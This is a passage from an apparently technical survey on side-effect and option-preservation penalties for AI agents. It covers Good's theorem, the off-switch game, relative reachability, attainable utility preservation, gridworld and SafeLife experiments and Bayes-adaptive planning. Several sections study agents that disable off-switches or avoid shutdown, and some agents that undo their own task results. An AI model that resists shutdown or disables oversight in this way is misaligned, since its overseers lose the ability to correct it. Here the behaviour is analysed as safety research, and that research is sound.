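In the valley, where QOV is 3 and SOV is 0, a penalty weight of 1 makes the agent wait when it should develop for any first-period payoff between 3 and 6. The loss is the amount by which NPV exceeds QOV plus SOV, so it is small near the bottom of this range and approaches $\lambda\,\mathrm{QOV}$ near the top. At a payoff of 5.9, the agent loses 2.9. The range is widest where the agent expects to learn the most, and it vanishes where QOV is zero. The penalty never makes the agent develop when it should have waited.

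This calculation assumes that the charge lapses after the first period, but a penalty written into the reward function would normally apply at every step. If the agent is charged 3 for developing in either period, it values waiting at ½ × (6 − 3) = 1.5. With a first-period payoff of 4, it values developing at once at only 1, so it still waits and still loses 1. It now errs only when the first-period payoff is between 3 and 4.5, a narrower range than before, because the charge falls on both plans. But a large permanent charge can do a different kind of harm. With a charge of 7, the agent won't develop even after learning that development would yield 6. In the original valley it then gets 0 when it could have had 3, while the non-anticipating planner without any charge gets 2.

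Lidayan and colleagues give a formula that puts all these losses on one scale. An agent's expected shortfall from the Bayes-optimal result is the sum, over its steps, of the gap in value between the best action and the one it chose. The non-anticipating planner that develops for 2 when waiting is worth 3 has a gap of 3 − 2 = 1. The Bayes-adaptive agent that waits because of the charge when development is worth 4 has a gap of 4 − 3 = 1. An added reward can help only by reducing such gaps, and an agent that already picks the best action by this measure has none.

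### Good's theorem

The agent's willingness to wait for news is an instance of a general result in decision theory. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free information before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces an early version to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had sketched another in an unpublished note in the 1920s. Let $f$ range over the available actions, $u$ be utility, and $E$ range over the things the agent might learn. Then

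$$\sum_E P(E)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}[u(f)\mid E] \;\ge\; \max_f \mathbb{E}[u(f)]$$

The inequality holds because the agent could ignore the news and take the action that looks best now, which would achieve the right-hand side on average. Choosing the best action for each piece of news must do at least as well. The inequality is strict unless one action is best whatever the agent learns.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates this with a race between two horses. A bet on either horse wins $1 if that horse comes first and loses $2 otherwise. The horses are equally likely to win, so both bets lose money on average and the best choice is not to bet. But one horse wins three times in four in the rain, and the other wins three times in four in sunshine. After an accurate weather forecast, the right bet is worth ¾ × $1 − ¼ × $2 = $0.25 on average, so the gambler should listen to the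 forecast before deciding whether to bet.

QOV cannot be negative because Good's theorem applies to the second-period decision about a valley that is still wild. But the information isn't free, since waiting for it means giving up the first-period payoff. If biologists could report before the first decision, a planner facing a first-period payoff of 4 would develop at once in the good case, for a payoff of 10, and never in the bad case. The average payoff would rise from 4 to 5, so a Bayesian planner would take the report. It declines to wait for the same report only when waiting would lose more than the report is worth.

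In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out what the proof assumes. Looking must not change the available actions or their results. As an example of a look that breaks this condition, he cites a film in which Lou Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. The decision theory must also keep actions separate from the states of the world they act on. The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an action partly for what choosing it would indicate about the world. Such an agent may refuse a free look if it foresees that looking would lead it to choose an action that indicates something bad about the world.

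The agent must also be certain that it will update by conditioning (applying Bayes' rule to what it learns) and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a parasite in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so he would be better off without the result. Neth argues that no agent should be completely certain that it will update and choose correctly, since any physical system can malfunction, and that even a small doubt can make it rational to refuse free information.

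A defender of the Bayesian view can answer part of this. In the original valley, a planner that expects to misread the news is in the same position as one with an unreliable survey, and should develop at once if it expects to misread the news more than one time in six. An agent whose model includes its own misreadings will reach that conclusion without a penalty. But this answer works only if the model includes them. An agent that wrongly assumes its updating is perfect will wait too often, and a penalty on development would make that worse.

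### The off-switch game

The same reasoning applies when the agent might learn a human's wishes. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot can carry out an action at once, which is worth $U$ to the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it does not know $U$.

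A rational human lets the robot go ahead when $U$ is positive and switches it off when $U$ is negative. Deferring is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, whereas the better of acting and stopping at once is worth only $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$. The robot's incentive to defer is the difference:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0) \;\ge\; 0$$

The robot's gain from letting the human decide is strictly positive if the robot assigns some probability to $U$ being positive and some to $U$ being negative. If the robot would otherwise have acted, the gain is the harm avoided when the human stops it. For a robot that would otherwise have switched itself off, the gain is the benefit of the actions the human allows.

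*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game. A robot assistant can book its owner, Alice, into an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, Alice approves six times in ten, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Even if the range is −10 to 90, so that the robot is 90% sure she wants the hotel, asking is still slightly better, at 40.5 against 40.

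This $\Delta$ is the same quantity as the valley's QOV. If $U$ is +6 or −6 with equal probability, deferring is worth 3 and deciding at once is worth 0. The robot keeps its off switch working for the same reason that the planner leaves the valley wild, and the designers did not have to reward it for this. *The Off-Switch Game* contrasts this with earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues, who tried adding terms to an agent's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. At best, they could make the agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

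In the game, Alice loses nothing when the robot asks. If asking does cause a loss, the robot should ask only when $\Delta$ is larger than that loss, and a penalty for acting without permission leads to the same double counting as in the valley example. Suppose the robot is 90% sure about the hotel, and waiting for Alice's answer would lower the value to her by 3. Asking is then worth 37.5 and booking at once is worth 40, so the robot should book. A penalty of 5 for booking without asking lowers the robot's score for booking to 35, so it asks, which leaves Alice 2.5 worse off on average.

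The result holds only if the robot is uncertain about $U$ and the human's decisions track it. A robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by asking, and would lose by asking someone who might answer wrongly. If the human lets the robot proceed with a fixed probability $p$, regardless of $U$, deferring is worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the better of acting and stopping. The human must also be able to judge the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a robot with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational.

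### Risk aversion and what the view concedes

Designers may want an agent that does more to avoid disasters than one that maximises the average payoff. On the Bayesian view, they should include that preference in the utility function. Suppose they count each unit of overall loss three times. With a first-period payoff of 4, developing the valley at once leads to a total of 10 or −2. The −2 now counts as −6, so developing is worth 2 on average. Waiting leads to 6 or 0 and is still worth 3, so the agent waits, which is the right choice by the designers' own standard.

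A flat penalty of 3 gives the same answer in this case but not in every case. If developing at once yielded 5.5, the worst total would be −0.5. An agent with the right utility function would count that total as −1.5, value developing at 5 and waiting at 3, and develop. An agent that maximised the plain average minus the penalty would value developing at only 2.5, and so would wait. They disagree because the penalty depends on the option that is lost, while the designers were concerned with how badly things could turn out.

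One reason to put caution into an agent's utilities, and not into the rule that combines them with probabilities, is that a cautious rule removes the guarantee that the agent will accept free information. Some decision theories, such as risk-weighted expected utility, give extra weight to an action's worst outcomes. Neth points out that agents following them may turn down free information because they give special weight to the chance that it will mislead them. Such an agent could have a reason not to ask Alice. This doesn't settle which theory is right. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that theories of this kind describe many people's preferences better than expected utility does, and people may want agents that share those preferences.

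Under this view, a penalty may still help real agents. The one-line proof ranks policies by $J$, the expected reward under the agent's own prior and reward function. If either is wrong, $J$ is not what the designers care about, and the penalised policy may do better by their measure. The proof also assumes that the agent can find $\pi^*$, but exact planning usually takes too much computation, and even exact conditioning can be too hard. Lidayan and colleagues attribute the success of added rewards to correcting for agents that ignore the value of information or start with poor estimates of what physical states are worth. Fisher and Hanemann explained QOV in a similar way.

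## The view that penalties protect against a wrong reward function

Option-preservation penalties were proposed on the assumption that the reward function is wrong and that its designers may notice only after the agent has done irreversible damage.

### Reward design as a repeated game

Turner and colleagues describe reward design in *Conservative Agency* as a repeated game. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent computes and follows the best policy for it, and the designers then correct the function. The aim is to keep the agent's regret low over the whole game. Regret is the gap between what the agent achieved under the correct reward function and the most it could have achieved. Going to the wrong place adds a little regret in one round, while breaking expensive equipment adds regret in every later round, however good the corrections are.

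The agent doesn't know the correct reward function, so it can't protect that function directly. The proposal relies on a guess that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes with the ability to achieve others. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine can't make any kind of widget. If this holds widely enough, an agent can protect the correct goal by protecting arbitrary ones. Turner and colleagues do not assume that the correct reward function is among the ones the agent protects. They also doubt that designers can list a reasonable set of candidate reward functions, which a Bayesian agent would need for its prior.

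Alexander Turner first proposed this penalty in a 2018 blog post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, where he compared it to regularisation in statistics. A statistician who fits a curve to a small sample may penalise complicated curves to avoid overfitting, because the sample does not represent the population perfectly. With perfect data, the penalty would be unnecessary. Turner says the same of an agent that had worked out people's preferences exactly: "We wouldn't have to regularize." The two camps therefore agree that an agent with perfect knowledge needs no penalty, but disagree about an agent that has only a correct prior.

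### Relative reachability

A simple way to penalise irreversible actions is to check whether the agent could still get back to a baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Their alternative, relative reachability, asks how much harder it has become to reach every state. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps from state $x$ to state $y$ under policy $\pi$, and let $\gamma_r$ be a discount factor. Then

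$$\mathrm{Reach}(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(\mathrm{Reach}(s'_t;s)-\mathrm{Reach}(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is the baseline state and $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. The agent's reward falls by $\lambda$ times $d_{RR}$.

Suppose the robot can be on the near or the far side of the room, the vase can be whole or broken, and any crossing takes one step. That makes four states. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, and with a robot that stayed on the near side as the baseline, the reachabilities are:

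| State to reach | After doing nothing | After going around | After going through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near side, vase whole | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Far side, vase whole | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Near side, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Far side, vase broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |

Going around lowers the reachability of two states by 0.1 and 0.09, so the penalty is 0.19 ÷ 4 = 0.0475. Going through lowers reachability by 1 and 0.9, so the penalty is 0.475, ten times as much. Without discounting ($\gamma_r = 1$), the penalty is 0 for going around and ½ for going through.

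In a room with many vases, the undiscounted penalty grows with each vase broken, but by less each time. Breaking the first vase puts half of all states out of reach, so the penalty is ½. Breaking a second puts half of the remaining states out of reach, which raises the penalty to ¾, and by the hundredth vase the increase is close to zero.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. The designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$, which may be random. Write $Q_i(s,a)$ for the most the agent could collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ for doing nothing. In *Conservative Agency*, the agent then maximises

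$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the vase example has two auxiliary goals. The first is to have flowers in the vase at the end of the day, which is worth 10. The second is to lay a carpet along the direct path, which is worth 6 if the robot must first move the vase and 7 if the path is already clear. Smashing the vase changes the attainable values from 10 and 6 to 0 and 7. The total change is 10 + 1 = 11, which is 0.69 when divided by the original total of 16. Going around leaves both goals as attainable as before, if we ignore the time it takes, so it incurs no penalty.

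The denominator stops the penalty from depending on whether the designers score their auxiliary goals out of 10 or out of 1,000, but it doesn't adjust for the units of the main reward. Turner and colleagues prove that if designers multiply the main reward by some number, they must multiply $\lambda$ by the same number to keep the agent's behaviour unchanged. For example, if the main reward counts only the 7 minutes that the robot saves by going through all day, the penalty stops the robot from smashing the vase only if $\lambda$ exceeds 7 ÷ 0.6875, or about 10.2. If the designers count seconds instead, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 611.

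This makes it hard to take literally Turner and colleagues' loose reading of $\lambda$ as the strength of the designers' suspicion, because switching from minutes to seconds multiplies $\lambda$ by sixty without changing how suspicious the designers are. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) notes that $\lambda$ generally has to convert units as well. It also mentions two other readings. In one, the penalty encodes prior knowledge and $\lambda$ controls how far the agent may move from it. In the other, $\lambda$ sets how heavily the agent is penalized for breaking an implied constraint.

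In practice, designers have to find $\lambda$ by trial. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the agent may jump from doing nothing to doing harm between one setting and the next. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that designers may not recognise the harmful range, because an agent may foresee long-term effects that they miss. The vase robot makes such a jump at 10.2. It goes around the vase all day when $\lambda$ is just above that value and smashes it on the first pass when $\lambda$ is just below. It never plans to spare the vase only until noon, whatever the value of $\lambda$, because smashing it in the afternoon would incur the same penalty as in the morning and save one minute less.

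### Choosing what to compare with

Both penalties need a baseline, and a bad one can make the agent behave worse than it would without a penalty. The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. Once the diner eats the sushi, the agent cannot restore the starting state, so an agent with either penalty took the dish off the belt. That agent scored 0, and an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, on a scale where 0 is the unwanted behaviour and 1 is the best possible.

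The inaction baseline compares the present with a world in which the agent had never acted. Since the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, the agent now leaves it alone. In another task, the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent continues to be penalized after rescuing it. With the discounted relative reachability penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. It scored 0, compared with 0.98 without a penalty.

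The stepwise inaction baseline, introduced with AUP, compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. This baseline can miss delayed harm, as when the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later. To catch such harm, the agent has to simulate several steps ahead for both acting and doing nothing, assuming that it stays idle afterwards in each case. Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability and AUP both did well with this baseline in every world where they tried it. For each combination, they used the best of eight penalty weights, judged by a performance score hidden from the agent, but designers who had such a score for a real task would not need the penalty.

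Later work found cases where the stepwise baseline gives the wrong penalty. Krakovna and colleagues themselves mention a car on a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent gets no extra penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door and gets no credit for closing it, although the owners would want it closed. Lindner and colleagues concluded that no existing baseline allowed an agent to undo its side effects without also encouraging it to undo the results of its task.

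### Charging for losses or for any change

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while AUP penalizes any change, including improvements. In the example above, smashing the vase made it easier to lay a carpet, so AUP added 1 to the penalty. Turner and colleagues defend this choice with the case of an agent that expects its designers to switch it off. If the agent avoids shutdown, it can achieve more of almost every goal than if it had done nothing, so a penalty on losses would not apply. A penalty on any change discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown, so the designers can still correct it.

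The drawback, as Krakovna and colleagues warn, is that penalizing every change can also discourage desirable ones. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for every kilogram of waste it releases. The controller may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen, and no value of $\lambda$ would correct that. To distinguish the two, the designers would have to build their own values into the auxiliary functions, and they could get those wrong too.

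### What the penalised agent leaves out

Unlike a Bayes-adaptive agent, an agent with either penalty treats the stated reward as certain, subtracts the penalty and solves the resulting MDP. Its model does not include designers who might change the reward function, so it assigns no option value to the later correction. A penalty for losing options therefore does not count that value twice.

Suppose again that the stated reward counts only saved minutes, and that at noon the designers correct it to match what the owners say. The robot needs a penalty above 7 to spare the vase in the morning, because it believes that sparing the vase means giving up all 7 minutes. In fact, waiting until noon costs 1 minute. What the robot achieves, by the owners' standards, then depends on what happens to the penalty:

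| | Owners want the vase | Owners do not want it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Penalty above 7, lifted at noon | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Penalty above 7, still in force after noon | 10 | 0 | 5 |

If the designers lift the penalty at noon, the robot does as well as a Bayes-adaptive robot with a correct prior, although it has no prior. If they leave the penalty in force, the robot keeps protecting a vase that nobody wants and does worse than it would have without a penalty. The designers therefore have to revise the penalty as well as the reward.

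Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agents are closer to the Bayesian view, since they treat the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. Krakovna and colleagues object that this method assumes the stated reward is correct in the environment the designers wrote it for. If the designers forgot the vase there too, the agent has no reason to doubt that vases are worthless. A penalty does not depend on that assumption, but the agent still has to compute the penalty with its own world-model, and Naiff and Goel point out that this model will always be imperfect.

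### The gridworld experiments

The two main experiments on AUP date from 2019 and 2020, and both used small agents that learned a simple grid game from scratch. *Conservative Agency* reports the first. It used five tiny worlds, each of which tests for one kind of unwanted behaviour:

- **Options:** pushing a crate into a corner, from which the agent can't get it out
- **Damage:** bumping into a human who is pacing back and forth
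- **Correction:** disabling an off-switch
- **Offset:** rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- **Interference:** stopping a pallet that is on its way to a human

The agent could see a reward of 1 for completing its task. The researchers also recorded a hidden score of −2 if it did the unwanted thing. They gave AUP 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1, and set $\lambda$ to 0.67. All the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, except a standard agent with no penalty and a "model-free" version of AUP, which learned only from experience.

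| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
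| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The model-free version failed Correction because it looks only one step ahead. After waiting one step, it can still disable the switch, so waiting appears to lose almost nothing. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a single auxiliary goal of staying switched on. At their discount factor of 0.996, the goal is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it first does nothing for one step, a difference of 1. If the agent instead simulates doing nothing until shutdown, the difference is 250.

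Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but the comparison is more informative about the choice of baseline and deviation than about the choice between states and goals. The tested version used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses, and AUP failed the same two tests when the researchers gave it those settings one at a time. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with AUP's settings.

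The study's most surprising result was that five random auxiliary functions were enough to protect the crate in Options. If the ability to achieve one goal had little to do with the ability to achieve others, the designers would have needed an enormous number of functions before one happened to protect the crate. This supports the guess behind the repeated game, at least in worlds with a few dozen states, where a crate stuck in a corner makes a large share of those states unreachable. The results also depended on $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ was small, side effects returned. When it was above 1, the agent never reached the goal, because doing so earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable and incurred a penalty of exactly $\lambda$.

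### SafeLife

The second experiment used SafeLife, a test suite that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It is a game with billions of possible states, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. An agent earns reward by building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which don't affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

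Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, gave AUP a single auxiliary reward function. They let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each observation into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent learned for a million steps how well it could pursue that reward, then trained on its real task with the penalty. They compared this agent with one trained without a penalty using PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

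| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

An agent with a simpler penalty, for any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent when removing red cells and when building among more green cells, but it earned less reward. In the task where new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward.

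These results show that an AUP penalty can work in a world with too many states to list, but they are uneven. The researchers tuned their settings only on the first task, where AUP reduced side effects most, and they tested agents in the same environments they had trained them in. When they raised the final value of $\lambda$ well above its default of 0.1, the agent stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary functions gave worse results than one, which surprised the researchers because additional functions had helped in the small gridworlds.

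The penalty also raised the agent's stated reward. It could not have done so if the agent had already been maximising that reward, so the agent without a penalty must have been falling short of the maximum. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty helped partly by making the agent learn faster. If they are right, some of the benefit had nothing to do with errors in the reward function.

Later researchers still compare actions with a cautious default, but they measure the difference in new ways. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusts $\lambda$ automatically in response to observed harm.

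### Has anyone tested the penalties against a Bayesian agent?

The closest attempt is *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, in which Turner and colleagues turn the repeated game into a problem that a Bayesian agent could solve. This is the model described earlier, where a human reveals the true reward function with probability $p$ at each step. The agent's best objective until then can also be written as

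$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\;\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[V_R^*(s_i^{\varnothing})\big] - V_R^*(s_i)\Big]$$

with the discount factor still $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $\bar R$ is the average reward function, $s_i$ is the state after $i$ steps, and $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state the agent would have reached by following a fixed default policy, such as doing nothing. The second term looks like an option-preservation penalty, with $p/(1-p)$ in the place of $\lambda$. The weight is 0.11 if the chance of a correction is one in ten at each step, and 1 if it is one in two. In this formula, then, the weight depends on how soon the correction is likely to come, and doubts about the reward enter through the range of functions in the average.

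The formula only partly matches AUP because it lets gains in one goal make up for losses in another, whereas AUP penalizes both. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived any existing penalty as a solution to their problem.

They then used the new problem to evaluate AUP in Options and Damage. The agent acted on the stated reward for ten steps, and the researchers assumed that it then learned the true reward and pursued it perfectly. Across 1,000 random true rewards, AUP outperformed an agent with no penalty 78% of the time in Options but only 49% of the time in Damage, where the typical difference was close to zero. The researchers drew AUP's auxiliary functions from the same distribution as the true rewards, which gave the penalty the advantage of something like a correct prior. AUP did far better when the true reward was the stated task plus a penalty for the side effect,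 which is the case its designers had in mind.

That study, too, compared the penalised agent with an agent that had no penalty. No published experiment appears to have compared a penalised agent with a Bayes-adaptive one. With a correct prior and exact planning, the Bayes-adaptive agent could not do worse on average than the penalised one, so a test would be informative only if the Bayes-adaptive agent's prior was wrong or its planning was limited. Turner and colleagues suggest that existing penalties may do reasonably well whatever the true distribution is, but they leave establishing this to future work.

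## The view that penalties stand in for planning that is too costly

The proof that a penalty cannot help a Bayes-adaptive agent assumes that the agent can find its best plan. On a third view of option-preservation penalties, this assumption fails even when the reward function and the prior are both right. Exact planning is infeasible beyond small problems, so real agents use approximations, and the usual ones leave out some or all of the value of future learning. A penalty can then restore the missing value, as the economists' charge on development does for a planner that ignores learning.

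### Why exact planning is out of reach

A Bayes-adaptive agent must choose an action for every combination of physical state and belief, called a hyper-state. In *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, Arumugam and Singh (2022) show that the computation for a standard planning method grows with the product of the numbers of hyper-states, actions, physical states, candidate models and time steps. In a small world with 100 physical states, 4 actions, 100 time steps and ten candidate models, an agent that rounds every probability to a tenth can hold 92,378 different beliefs, and the product is about 3.7 trillion. With twenty candidate models, the product is more than 400 times as large.

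A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty. According to *Bayes-CPACE* (2018), planning over beliefs is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is finite. It is therefore among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and no known method solves every case quickly. When the horizon is infinite, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

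Those results cover planning over beliefs in general, but the problem remains hard even with only a few candidate models. Chades, Carwardine and colleagues (2021), in *MOMDPs*, studied conservation managers who must protect the threatened Gouldian finch without knowing which model of its population is right. They proved that this restricted problem is also PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon. *Fast tracking stationary MOMDPs for adaptive management problems* (2017) reports that, in practice, solvers converge very slowly on all but trivial cases. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, call a similar class of problems tractable in the sense that an algorithm can approximate the answer to any precision with limited memory, though it may still take far too long.

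Exact Bayesian planning is feasible for some problems. Arumugam and Singh measure difficulty by the "information horizon", the number of steps the agent needs, in the worst case, before it has nothing left to learn. From then on, it can plan as if it knew the true model. The valley has an information horizon of one step, which is why we could solve it by hand. Kolter and Ng (2009) note in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* that an exact solution is also feasible for the slot-machine problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among machines with unknown payouts. But no pull of a slot machine destroys anything, so this example is little help with irreversible actions.

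### What the shortcuts leave out

The simplest shortcut is to plan with the average of the candidate models, as the non-anticipating planner does. In the valley, this misses the whole QOV of 3. Lidayan and colleagues argue that many common learning algorithms, including policy-gradient methods and Q-learning, have the same defect because they choose actions as if their current estimates were final.

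A second shortcut is to draw one model at random from the posterior, solve it, and act on the solution until the next draw. Suppose developing the valley now is worth 2 on average. If the planner draws the good case, developing at once yields 8 and waiting yields 6, so it develops. If it draws the bad case, the values are −4 and 0, so it waits. It waits half the time and averages 2.5, between the 2 of the non-anticipating planner and the 3 of the Bayes-adaptive one. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that this method cannot deliberately choose an action whose only benefit is information, because there is nothing to find out within a single model.

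Dearden and colleagues estimate the value of information directly, but only one step ahead. Their agent treats the value of each action, $q_{s,a}$, as uncertain and asks what it would gain by learning that value exactly. Let $a_1$ be the action with the highest average value and $a_2$ the runner-up. Then

$$\mathrm{Gain}_{s,a}(q) = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}[q_{s,a_2}] - q & \text{if } a = a_1 \text{ and } q < \mathbb{E}[q_{s,a_2}] \\ q - \mathbb{E}[q_{s,a_1}] & \text{if } a \neq a_1 \text{ and } q > \mathbb{E}[q_{s,a_1}] \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

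The first line applies when the agent learns that the favourite is worse than the runner-up, and the second when it learns that another action is better than the favourite. Averaging the gain over the possible values of $q$ gives the value of perfect information, VPI. The agent picks the action with the highest $\mathbb{E}[q_{s,a}] + \mathrm{VPI}(s,a)$.

This rule was built for exploration, and it picks the wrong action in the valley. Developing is worth 8 or −4, an average of 2, and waiting is worth 6 or 0, an average of 3, so waiting has the higher expected value. But the VPI of developing is ½ × (8 − 3) = 2.5, and the VPI of waiting is ½ × (2 − 0) = 1. The totals are 4.5 and 4, so the agent develops. The rule adds the benefit of discovering that developing is good, although an agent that has already developed can't use that discovery. Adding it makes sense only if the agent will face the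 same choice again.

Kolter and Ng add a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried. Their planner uses the average model with its belief held fixed, and adds

$$\frac{\beta}{1 + \alpha_0(s,a)}$$

to the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Here $\alpha_0$ counts how often the agent has done so, including imaginary trials that stand for the prior. They prove that if $\beta$ is twice the square of the planning horizon, the bonus is at least as large as anything the agent could gain by learning. The agent then performs almost as well as the Bayes-optimal one on all but a limited number of steps. The price is overcorrection. With a horizon of ten steps and rewards of at most 1, the agent can never collect more than 10, yet the formula gives a bonus of 100 for an action with a count of one. Kolter and Ng note that capping the bonus at 10 preserves the proof.

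Their guarantee offers little protection to a vase. It doesn't limit when the bad steps can occur, and it compares the agent with the best policy from its current state. Once the vase is broken, the agent is compared with the best policy available with a broken vase. The bonus may even encourage the damage, because a robot that has gone around the vase a hundred times and never through it earns a larger bonus for going through. An exploration bonus and an option-preservation penalty can both make up for missing foresight, but here the bonus favors breaking the vase and the penalty discourages it.

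Tree search comes closest to the full calculation. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) describes a method in which the agent repeatedly draws a model from its current belief, simulates one possible future in it, and records the result at each step. The agent groups these results by the whole history of actions and observations, so it can plan to act differently depending on what it observes.

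In the valley, the simulated futures that begin with waiting bring either good news or bad news. If the search at first tries second-period actions at random, waiting averages 0. As the search comes to favour developing after good news and holding back after bad, its estimate rises towards 3. Guez and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the Bayes-optimal values as the number of simulations grows without limit. With a limited number, the planner may miss part of the value of learning, or all of it if the news lies beyond the depth of the search.

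The search also has to cover uncertainty about the reward. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) points out that this planner has beliefs about how the world changes but not about the reward. Without an extension, it could not predict the owners' announcement about the vase, however long it searched.

### How far recent methods reach

Newer methods improve these approximations or reduce the computation they need, but they don't make exact planning feasible. In the most ambitious methods, an agent practises on many tasks drawn from the prior until a neural network has learned how to act while still learning about a task, so the agent has little to compute when it meets a new one. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this line of work up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent and notes that Bayes-optimal behaviour generally remains too hard to compute.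 *VariBASed* (2026) combines learned beliefs with planning by simulation. It describes the exact policy as intractable for most interesting problems, and says the exact belief is usually intractable too.

Such an agent foresees only the kinds of learning that mattered in its training. If it never faced a training task in which it discovered a vase's value only later, training gave it no reason to avoid breaking one.

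Other recent work is closer to the older shortcuts. *EUBRL* (2025) uses the agent's uncertainty to guide exploration, but it still solves the average model while holding the belief fixed, then updates the belief and solves again. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) extends the Bayes-adaptive problem to goals written in a formal language that can express requirements such as "always avoid this".

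*Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies the Bayes-adaptive approach to reasoning by language models, and illustrates it with a branching tree that has a reward at only one of its end points. With ten levels of branching, the tree has 1,024 end points, so an agent that always takes the same route finds the reward in one case out of 1,024. An agent that remembers its failures and tries other routes always finds it eventually. The example shows the benefit of learning, but not of anticipating that learning. A non-anticipating planner that updated after each failure would also find the reward, because a wrong turn in this tree can be undone.

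### How large the correction should be

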